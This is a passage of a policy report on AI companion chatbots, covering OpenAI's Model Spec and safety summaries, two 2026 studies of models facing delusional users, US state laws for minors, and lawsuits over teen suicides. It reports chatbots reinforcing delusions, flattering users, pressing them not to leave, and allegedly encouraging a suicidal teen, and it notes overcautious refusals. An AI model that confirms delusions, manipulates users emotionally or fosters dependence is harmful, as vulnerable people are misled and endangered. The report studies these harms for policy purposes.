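In October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. If that means a 50% rise in the share of safe replies, the earlier model answered safely in at most two-thirds of the test cases. The May tests must have been harder than the October ones, so the 95% figure did not measure how safe ChatGPT was in long conversations generally.

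The May update also dealt with warning signs spread over several conversations. A separate model now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, when it detects signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use these notes in a later conversation, where a question about medicine doses might otherwise look innocent. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and doesn't use them to personalise ChatGPT. In tests spanning several conversations, they helped GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, give safe responses 39% more often in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% more often in harm-to-others cases. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

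A chatbot needs memory to notice a pattern, but that memory also makes it feel more intimate. The summaries partly solve this problem because they are separate from the memory that lets ChatGPT ask about Tuesday's exam. So far they cover only suicide, self-harm and violence. A teenager who says goodnight to the chatbot at 4 a.m. for sixty nights in a row wouldn't trigger one. Extending them to emotional dependence would mean keeping summaries on many more people, most of whom are in no danger, and would raise the same privacy problem as the Chinese rules.

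### Written rules about closeness

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Each rule has a level of authority. Users can override rules at the lower levels, for instance by asking ChatGPT to swear, but nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October added a root rule called "Respect real-world ties". The rule forbids ChatGPT from engaging in any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with people, and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by flirting first. If a user writes that they are feeling a little lonely tonight, the model should say it is sorry and offer to talk, but should not say that it wishes it could hold them or that talking to them makes it so happy.

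The rule allows users to feel attached to the chatbot. When a user confesses romantic feelings, the approved answer is that this is okay if it isn't harming their relationships or making them withdraw from the rest of life. In the forbidden answer, the chatbot claims a special connection with the user and says it sees them as others never could. In the 2 a.m. conversation, the chatbot would almost certainly break the rule by saying "I'll be sad without you", whatever the teenager's age.

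Root rules also apply to developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models. As written, they bar a small company from using those models to make an AI girlfriend that acts jealous, even if its adult customers want one. That would make the Model Spec broader than most of the laws covered so far, though it applies only to OpenAI's models.

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse sexual or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers, refuse to help them conceal harm, and encourage them to involve trusted adults. A revision in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relational behaviour are appropriate with them. These rules depend on OpenAI's age prediction to identify teenagers.

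In its release notes, OpenAI also mentions smaller changes that never became rules. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Users who want to go to bed may find it easier to stop chatting when the last message doesn't end on a cliffhanger.

### Tests by outside researchers

OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the model and graded the results itself, so it could have overstated the improvement. However, two independent 2026 studies of its models both suggest that the improvement is real.

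In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how five models responded to "Lee", a fictional user with depression and dissociation who believed he was living in a computer simulation. A researcher who had consulted psychiatrists and published case reports played Lee. By the end of his 116-turn conversation with ChatGPT, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, had claimed to be conscious and was helping him log evidence for the simulation, and Lee believed he could edit reality.

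The researchers gave each model the whole conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, presenting the chatbot's side as the model's own replies. They then sent further messages from Lee, and human raters scored the responses for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and tended to get worse with more of the conversation. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 did well, and intervened more strongly when they had the earlier conversation. They often admitted earlier mistakes so that the change of direction wouldn't feel like a betrayal.

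The researcher held the original conversation with GPT-5 Instant in September 2025, so it shows how ChatGPT's default model could behave only weeks before the October update. GPT-5.2 Instant, released in December, resisted the delusion that GPT-5 Instant had helped to build. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the delusion developed gradually in the conversation with GPT-5 Instant, while GPT-5.2 received the whole story at once, which made the problem easier to see. The GPT-4o in this test was the original version from May 2024, not the one OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so undoing the April update hadn't been enough.

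Lee is only one user with one delusion. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 invented users, based on features of 40 real cases. The users believed that the AI was sentient or godlike, were emotionally dependent on it, or thought they had received a spiritual revelation. In each 16-turn conversation, the user chatted normally at first, became increasingly distressed, and by the last four turns was talking about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. Each user also had a second version with the same distress but no delusion, so that the researchers could separate the effects of the two. They ran 4,200 conversations with six models.

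GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. The four open-weight models confirmed it much more often, in 41% of replies for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. GPT-5.5 also seemed to do this without becoming cold. It was less dismissive of the user's feelings than Claude Haiku 4.5, whose replies were more clinical.

The weaker models noticed users' distress but failed to act on it. When the researchers asked them to assess it, they recognised it almost as often in deluded users as in the others. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, suggested professional or other help in 37% of its replies to users in danger, but in only 8% when the user was also deluded. The failure seemed to depend on how long a model had gone along with the user's story. In the conversations with delusions, models that had accepted the premise for many turns in a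 row were less likely to suggest help, whereas in the other conversations they were slightly more likely to.

Instructions alone fixed only part of the problem. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying made it less likely to enable harm, but the benefit disappeared when the user was deluded. Models did better when they were told to first decide whether the user was deluded and then write themselves advice on how to reply. But OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the messages without delusions. This is discouraging for small companies that build AI companions on open-weight models and rely on written instructions to make them safe.

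Both studies have limits. Aquilina and colleagues used simulated users and had a language model do the scoring, though it mostly agreed with human raters on safety. Sixteen turns is short compared with the hundreds or thousands in real cases. Neither study measured whether anyone's delusions got better or worse. Both tested the models without ChatGPT's filters, memory and safety summaries. The product could therefore be safer than these results suggest, or less safe if its memory reinforces a delusion.

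### Whether trained behaviour carries over

OpenAI can't train a model on every conversation it will have, so it has to hope that a model that learns to respond well to the clinicians' examples will also respond well to people whose delusions or loneliness take forms the examples don't cover.

The outside tests are some evidence that this happens, because the researchers wrote their own scenarios. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company can't count on it. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, it might learn to recommend a friend or therapist whenever the word "lonely" appears, without learning to avoid making people dependent on it. Such a model would pass many tests and still encourage dependence in a user who never says they are lonely.

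Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas (Kutasov et al., 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training them on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits. If the same is true of companionship, a provider may do better by teaching a model why dependence is harmful than by training it on hundreds of clingy messages and their corrections.

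Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside its models, was less optimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because some training carries over surprisingly far and some doesn't. A developer can't tell in advance which training will carry over, so it has to test each new model in conditions unlike those in its training.

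Time is the most important of those conditions for AI companions. A model might refuse in a test to become someone's only friend, but gradually take on that role over six months of roleplay. The longest conversation in these two studies had 116 turns, which an enthusiastic user could reach in a weekend.

Training can also carry over too far. A model that has learned to send desperate people to a therapist could easily start doing the same to someone who has had a bad day at work. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it was working to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", though it didn't attribute them to the October update.

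OpenAI has to repeat any success with each new model, because the new model could lose some of what the previous one learned. ChatGPT's default model went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in well under a year. OpenAI has at least added emotional reliance, psychosis and mania to its standard safety tests for new models.

### When the chatbot people know disappears

GPT-4o did badly in the test with Lee, but many people loved it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after an outcry from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that some users had become attached to the model, which was well known for its people-pleasing style.

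On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. It gave practical reasons: only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and newer models now had some of what people liked about it, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If the 0.1% is of all ChatGPT users, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were in revolt, partly because they found the newer model cold.

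Replika's users had a similar experience in February 2023, when its maker stopped the companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. Many complained that their partner had turned cold overnight, and the company later restored the old behaviour for existing customers. In a study, Do and colleagues found that distress in users' Reddit posts tends to rise after such changes.

People can also lose their companion through an age limit or the closure of an app. After a system-side change, the companion is still there but behaves like somebody else. It has the same name and may remember the same conversations, but it no longer says the things that made the user feel loved, which the user may take as rejection. Retraining a model also affects every user, including adults who were doing fine, while an age limit affects only the people it excludes.

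OpenAI also made this kind of switch during conversations. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that when its system detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By October it was using the retrained GPT-5 Instant for some of these conversations instead. ChatGPT tells users which model is answering if they ask. There are good safety reasons for the switch, since GPT-4o is a poor choice for someone in crisis. But it changes a voice the user trusts while they are in distress, and they may not know why.

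A change can distress people without being a mistake. People can grieve for something that was harming them, and more people would have become attached to GPT-4o if OpenAI had left it in place. But because of that distress, a provider should settle how a chatbot behaves before millions of people get to know it. The same correction causes much more distress a year later. If it is too late for that, giving users notice helps. OpenAI gave them 15 days in 2026, which was better than the sudden removal of August 2025 but not long for somebody ending a relationship. GPT-4o also remained available to developers, so users with some technical skill, or the patience to learn it, could set up their own version without ChatGPT's other safeguards.

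### Who decides what is good for the user

Every choice in the October update depends on a view of what a good life is. OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should encourage users to spend time with other people. Most people would agree with that, but someone who has been bullied for years, or who is housebound and has outlived their friends, may reasonably think that being told by a chatbot that they "deserve connection with others too" doesn't address their situation.

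OpenAI currently makes these choices. Any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and a group from across the company approves each revision. OpenAI also collects public comments and has changed the document in response. After the sycophancy episode, it said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. This process is more open than keeping the rules secret, but OpenAI can still ignore the public's advice and rewrite the rule on real-world ties at any time.

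Many GPT-4o users would have preferred to make the choice themselves, and they have a serious argument. Adults may drink, gamble, stay in bad marriages and spend every evening on video games, and nobody makes their friends less charming to protect them. A person who knows that ChatGPT is software and still wants it to be affectionate isn't mistaken about any fact. The British trial found no measurable damage to health from a month with a warm AI, so the case for protecting the average adult is fairly weak. It is also uncomfortable that a company sold people a warm companion, or at least let them find one in its product, and then told them that warmth was bad for them.

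OpenAI makes most of its models' rules defaults that users can change. It says that training models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. When it retired GPT-4o, it promised a version of ChatGPT for adults based on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

One reply to the argument from autonomy is that what people ask for isn't always a good guide to what they want, especially when the product has shaped their requests. Users who tried the April update liked it, and some people in the British trial came to want the AI more while liking it less. The argument is weakest for the people the October update was meant for. Lee would have chosen Anima over GPT-5.2 because Anima agreed that he could edit reality. An adult in that state hasn't made a free choice that others ought to respect, although it is often hard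 to tell from a conversation whether someone is in that state or merely has odd beliefs.

It makes sense to forbid some chatbot behaviours for everyone and let users adjust others. Confirming a delusion or running down the user's friends does harm that hardly anyone would choose with a clear head, so a provider can reasonably forbid it. Warmth, jokes and pet names are closer to a matter of taste, so a setting is enough. The Model Spec roughly follows this division, but has difficulty with a case that falls between the two, an adult who knowingly wants an exclusive romance with an AI and doesn't want to meet anybody. The root rule seems to deny them this, however clearly they ask. They can go to a company that offers it, which makes OpenAI's refusal easier to defend but also means that the rule protects only people who keep using ChatGPT.

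A third answer is that the public should decide, through its lawmakers. Stanford HAI's *AI's delusional spirals and what to do about them* reports that Stanford researchers who studied delusional conversations with chatbots want governments to treat the problem as a public health issue. They call for standards on flagging sensitive conversations, clear rules for when to escalate a crisis, and more openness about how companies tune their models for safety. Regulation would give people outside OpenAI a say and would bind providers that have no Model Spec. It would also leave governments to decide how affectionate a chatbot may be with an adult, and China's rules show that a government may want to add its own values.

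## California and New York in 2026: writing chatbot behaviour into law

In September and October 2026, the governors of California and New York signed laws on how a chatbot may talk to a child. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion chatbot laws that states had passed by that summer. Their common themes were notices, crisis protocols, safeguards for minors and bans on posing as a licensed professional. The two new laws also cover flattery, claims of emotion and the use of memory, which the earlier laws mostly did not. OpenAI's own rules cover some of the same behaviour, but the company can change them at any time.

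### What California requires

California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, requires a provider to assess the risks to children before it releases a new chatbot or substantially changes an existing one, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The provider must explain how it tested for these harms and, if it used only public benchmarks, why it ran no tests of its own. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce any risk it finds and publish a child safety policy.

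Children also get default settings that only a parent can change:

- A single session lasts no more than one hour, and the daily total is two hours.
- The chatbot sends no push notifications.
- The chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones, although a provider may turn memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective safeguards.

If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay as they are. These time limits are stricter than China's rules, which don't set a number of hours. The 16-year-old who was still chatting at 2 a.m. after more than two hours would have reached the limit an hour earlier. The statute has no explicit exception for a teenager who reaches the limit while talking about suicide.

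The crisis protocol must refer children to a crisis service. If the provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a helpline. It can't alert the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm.

The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that a provider must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. They include claiming to feel emotion, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

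A provider needs its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if it enters the market after that, and another every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI earned far less than that in 2025, so the early audits will probably cover companies like OpenAI and miss most apps sold as companions. The state's attorney general and the public get summaries, and the attorney general can obtain the full report if there is cause.

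### What New York bans

New York's S9051B forbids providers from offering twelve "unsafe AI companion features" to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. It does not require risk assessments, audits or time limits. The table compares the features listed in the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), with the closest rules in California.

| Banned in New York | Closest California rule |
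|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | No romantic interest; no claims of special understanding |
| Personal opinions and emotional appeals | None for opinions |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion |
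| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal matters learned more than 12 hours earlier, or in a previous session | Memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Regular notices that the chatbot is an AI |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general names them in regulations | None |
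| Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse | Much the same, plus harm to others |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging a child from telling adults about a problem; no encouraging them to hide their use |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | None in those terms |
| Sexually explicit material | Much the same |

California also forbids some things that New York doesn't mention, such as asking a child to buy something to keep the relationship going.

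New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Her office helped write the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

### When the laws take effect

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in the bill's text and reported by Levy. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and notes that the governor's approval memo may change the date. The date in the bill's text applies unless an amendment changes it.

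Eichen and Leong explain that California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of the new duties begin on 1 July.

SB 1119 deletes the special protections for minors in California's 2025 law, including the break reminders and the safeguards against sexual material, and it sets no later date for the deletion. The replacements don't start until July 2027. As written, the bill seems to give children less protection in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, although the suicide protocol for all users stays in force.

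### Asking for proof or forbidding conduct

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the data protection and AI nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that California has a governance framework of assessments, testing and audits, while New York has categorical prohibitions (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

The two states differ in emphasis, since California also lists behaviours. But a provider there that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, and could prove it, might comply even if the chatbot once told a child it was sad to see them go. New York's definition covers a feature that produces such a reply "at any point" in a conversation, and the provider can't use careful records as a defence.

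California's method can deal with problems lawmakers haven't thought of. If a new model makes children feel guilty in a new way, the company's tests might reveal it before release. However, the company assesses its own product, and the auditor mainly checks whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. A company can have a testing process and still miss a problem. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before launch, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

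New York's method is easier to check from outside. An investigator could open an account as a 14-year-old, chat for an evening and save the replies. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, argues that a company's policy against flattering children is little help to a regulator trying to find out what the chatbot told a particular child. The method's weakness is that a list of forbidden conduct doesn't specify how to recognise that conduct or how much testing is enough.

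### What it would take to ban flattery

New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" at least allows praise that a child has earned.

Suppose a 14-year-old in Buffalo pastes a history essay into a chatbot and asks, "Is my essay good?" The argument is clear, but two dates are wrong and the ending repeats the introduction. "This is brilliant, you're a born historian" is flattery by any definition. "Great start!" is harder to classify, because many teachers would write it in the margin.

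A provider could define flattery as rating a child's work more highly than a competent teacher would for a pupil of that age. This would settle many cases, but only where people share a standard, so it wouldn't help when a child asks whether their new haircut looks nice or whether they were right to fall out with a friend.

The provider would then need a test set. It could collect several hundred school essays of varying quality, have teachers grade them and ask the chatbot about each one. The set needs good essays too, or a chatbot that criticised everything would pass. Submitting the same essay twice, once as the child's own and once as a classmate's, would show whether the chatbot gives more praise when the child claims to be the author. Some of the simulated children should say they worked on the essay all weekend, or argue when the chatbot finds a fault, because a model that assesses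 the essay accurately at first may soften its assessment under pressure.

People would also disagree about the scores. Clinicians often disagreed when they rated ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, and teachers may disagree at least as often when they rate praise.

If the provider tests 3,000 replies and finds no flattery, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of its replies in similar conversations are flattering. But if 100,000 minors in New York each get 20 replies a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 2,000 flattering replies a day. At $25,000 each, the maximum penalty would be $50 million a day.

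A court is unlikely to impose that, and might not count each reply as a violation. The law bans "design features", so a provider could argue that a rare slip isn't a feature of its product. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is uncertain whether a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. In California, the provider would choose its own threshold and defend it as reasonable.

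New York's ban on personal opinions makes it even harder to respond to the essay. "I think your opening is strong" looks like an opinion framed as the chatbot's own, but "The opening is strong because it states your argument at once" might be allowed. A careful reply could be: "The argument is easy to follow, and the example in the second paragraph supports it well. Check the two dates, and cut the ending, which repeats the introduction."

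That is better feedback than "brilliant". But a company worried about fines might train its chatbot to leave out praise altogether, and a nervous nine-year-old would then get only corrections.

### Evidence for a rule on goodbyes

Testing whether a chatbot tries to keep a user from leaving is easier than testing for flattery. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps for this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. A GPT model played the user. After the companion's fourth reply, the model sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the answer. They collected 200 answers from each app.

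Two people read the answers independently and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In one, the chatbot implies that leaving will hurt it. In another, it asks questions to press the user to reply. In a third, it carries on as though the user had never said goodbye.

These tactics appeared after a very short chat, so they don't depend on months of shared history. Because the users were simulated, the test measures what the apps write, not how the messages affect people. That is enough to check compliance with a rule, and the test is easy to repeat. An inspector can compare an app's answer with a plain "good night" without first asking a teacher to grade anything.

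Neither state has a rule that clearly covers all three tactics. Brinsa reports that the New York bill sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave. The law does forbid "I'll be sad without you", but it less clearly forbids answering "good night" with "Wait, what are you doing tomorrow?", since that question isn't about the user's emotions. In California, the same reply might count as discouraging a break. China more directly requires the service to stop when a user asks to leave. New York's attorney general might be able to add a similar rule by regulation.

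### Doubts about limits on memory

The evidence for limiting memory is weaker, since memory had little effect on attachment in the British trial. Memory might still matter for a child who uses a companion for years, but no experiment covered so far shows that it does.

Privacy could be another reason. LaCasse reports that when Hochul signed the bill, she said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. But the law restricts how a chatbot uses this information and doesn't stop the company from storing it.

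The rule could also make a chatbot less safe. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's law may forbid the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. California's law avoids this problem because its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe.

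The problem is more serious when the subject is suicide rather than chocolate. OpenAI's safety summaries contain information about the user's mental health from a previous session. Read literally, New York's law would stop ChatGPT from using these summaries with the young people the law is most intended to protect. An exception like California's would solve this.

New York's two companion laws also create a possible loophole. The 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its memory and its unprompted questions about emotions, and the 2026 law bans both features for minors. A provider that removed them from its teenage version could argue that the 2025 law no longer covered that version or required it to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The 2026 law forbids chatbots from promoting suicide but doesn't require a referral. Few companies would want to make that argument in public, but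 lawmakers could easily close the loophole.

### Free speech

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that New York's vague wording raises free-speech concerns under the First Amendment. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, even to protect children. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, although it has long allowed states to keep sexual material from them. The ban on personal opinions therefore looks much more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the ban on sexual content, which looks fairly safe.

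New York forbids chatbots from suggesting that they are real or fictional human characters. Taken literally, this would stop a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson or a pirate in an adventure story, even if a child had asked for the game and understood that it was pretend.

Hochul accepted a similar objection in November 2026, when she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Hochul thought the bill too broad because it would have covered artistic and expressive content. Her chatbot law applies to fewer people, but it also takes little account of context.

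Supporters can reply that the laws regulate the design of a product, and that software telling a child "I love you" isn't expressing anybody's love. This is a good argument for banning claims of emotion, since states can already punish companies that deceive their customers. It is weaker for opinions, because "I think your second ending is better" deceives hardly anyone. If a court strikes down one of the twelve bans, the others can survive, because the law's provisions are separable. California's list of behaviours could face the same challenge, but its time limits and risk assessments depend less on what the chatbot says.

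### Vague rules and broad coverage

Gluck told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's law. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. A court might see this as harmless support or as illegal flattery. The attorney general can clarify such cases in regulations, but companies have only two months between the law's signing and its start date.

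California's bill drew almost the opposite complaint. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found it overly prescriptive and burdensome, and another group feared disproportionate costs for startups. The delay in audits for smaller companies partly addresses the second complaint. Vague rules would also be expensive for small companies, which may have no lawyer to interpret them.

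The vagueness matters more because New York's law covers so many products. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not anyone sells it as a companion. A research or technical tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so the law seems to cover a coding assistant that will also discuss a break-up. Bot Mutiny notes, however, that no ruling has settled this for general-purpose chatbots. Tech:NYC warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring and homework tools.

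Such wide coverage makes sense because young people also confide in general-purpose chatbots. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. But a rule that applies to every chatbot should forbid only things that no chatbot needs to do. A maths tutoring chatbot doesn't need to claim to be lonely, but it may teach worse if it can't use what a pupil told it last week about panicking in exams.

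### Losing warmth, and leaving out adults

A cautious company might make its chatbot less kind as well as less manipulative. New York lets a chatbot respond to feelings that a child raises, but not bring them up first. If a teenager who usually chats about football writes only "whatever" for an hour, the chatbot may not be able to ask whether something is wrong. California targets encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, which is closer to the actual concern and still allows a kind question.

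The average child may not lose much, if children are like the adults in the British trial, whose health was no better with a warm AI than with a cold one. But an average can't show how much one kind reply matters to a child who has told nobody else about being abused. California's law explicitly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

Both laws are meant to protect minors, although adults also become dependent on chatbots and develop delusions while using them. Lawmakers have a reason to treat adults differently, since adults have a stronger claim to choose their own company, and restrictions on what they may hear would be harder to defend in court. But that is a weak reason to let a chatbot encourage adults to avoid professional help.

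Some adults will get the protections anyway, because both laws can extend them to users whose age the provider hasn't checked. An adult who doesn't want to prove her age may therefore get a chatbot that can't flatter her. An adult with a worsening delusion can still keep a chatbot that agrees with him by proving his age.

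## Making providers answer for harm: lawsuits, a duty of care and approval before sale

The New York and California laws specify how a chatbot may talk to a child. Lawmakers and courts can also leave that decision to the provider and make it pay for the harm its product causes. The provider might then retrain the model, bar children or add a warning, depending on which it expects to work best or cost least. American families, and later state attorneys general, have tried to hold providers responsible since 2024, mostly under laws much older than chatbots.

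### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, at 14, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become addicted within months and felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. By her account, the chatbot asked him to stay faithful and, in their last exchange, urged him to "come home". He had quit his school basketball team and was spending more time alone. His therapist didn't know about the chatbot and blamed social media.

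In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the case. On such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid legal claim. The ruling therefore contains no finding about what the chatbot did to Sewell or why he died.

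Conway gave an early answer to whether a chatbot app is a product. If it is, strict liability can apply, and an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern "ideas or expressions within the app".

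The law professor Eric Goldman attacks this distinction in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that an app's design is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss its defects without discussing what it does. The line is hard to draw for a companion chatbot. The lack of age checks, one of the defects Conway cited, is clearly a matter of how the app works, but a message asking a boy to stay faithful looks more like expression. Taken literally, the ruling makes it easier to sue over a missing use-side measure than over the chatbot's own words. A court could avoid this by treating a general tendency to cling, which the company can train in or out, as part of the design.

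Conway also accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, which is the basis of a negligence claim. She let Garcia argue that the company should have warned her, since Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. On free speech, Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together.

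In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case before a jury heard it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms weren't immediately available. The families may have got what they wanted from the settlements, but other providers learned little about which design choices a court would condemn.

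The nearest thing to a verdict comes from a social media case. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor because of defective design, not because of anything people had posted.

### The Raine case and the defence of misuse

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death.

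In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In effect, OpenAI was answering his parents' claim that the system itself was dangerous by arguing that the danger came from how he used it.

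Misuse is usually a good defence in product cases only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Cars are not meant to be crashed, but manufacturers have to design for crashes because they know that crashes happen. OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen suicidal teenagers using ChatGPT, because most American teenagers use chatbots and the company has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users may be suicidal. The defence is stronger when a user deliberately tricks the chatbot, for example by pretending that a question is for a story. Even then, a court could ask whether a better safeguard would have withstood such a simple trick.

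The defence also looks stronger when the user sets out to harm somebody else. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it had no way of knowing his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This case is closer to the phishing example, where the harm depends on things the model can't observe, but how close depends on what the gunman told ChatGPT.

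Arguments about foreseeability can also put a company at a disadvantage in court for being open. OpenAI's estimate is useful to researchers, but future plaintiffs can also use it as evidence, while a company that made no such estimate could claim not to have known. Courts can partly correct this by asking what the company should have known, and a law can correct it more fully by requiring every provider to make such estimates.

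### What the states say OpenAI did

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the eight suits and share lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

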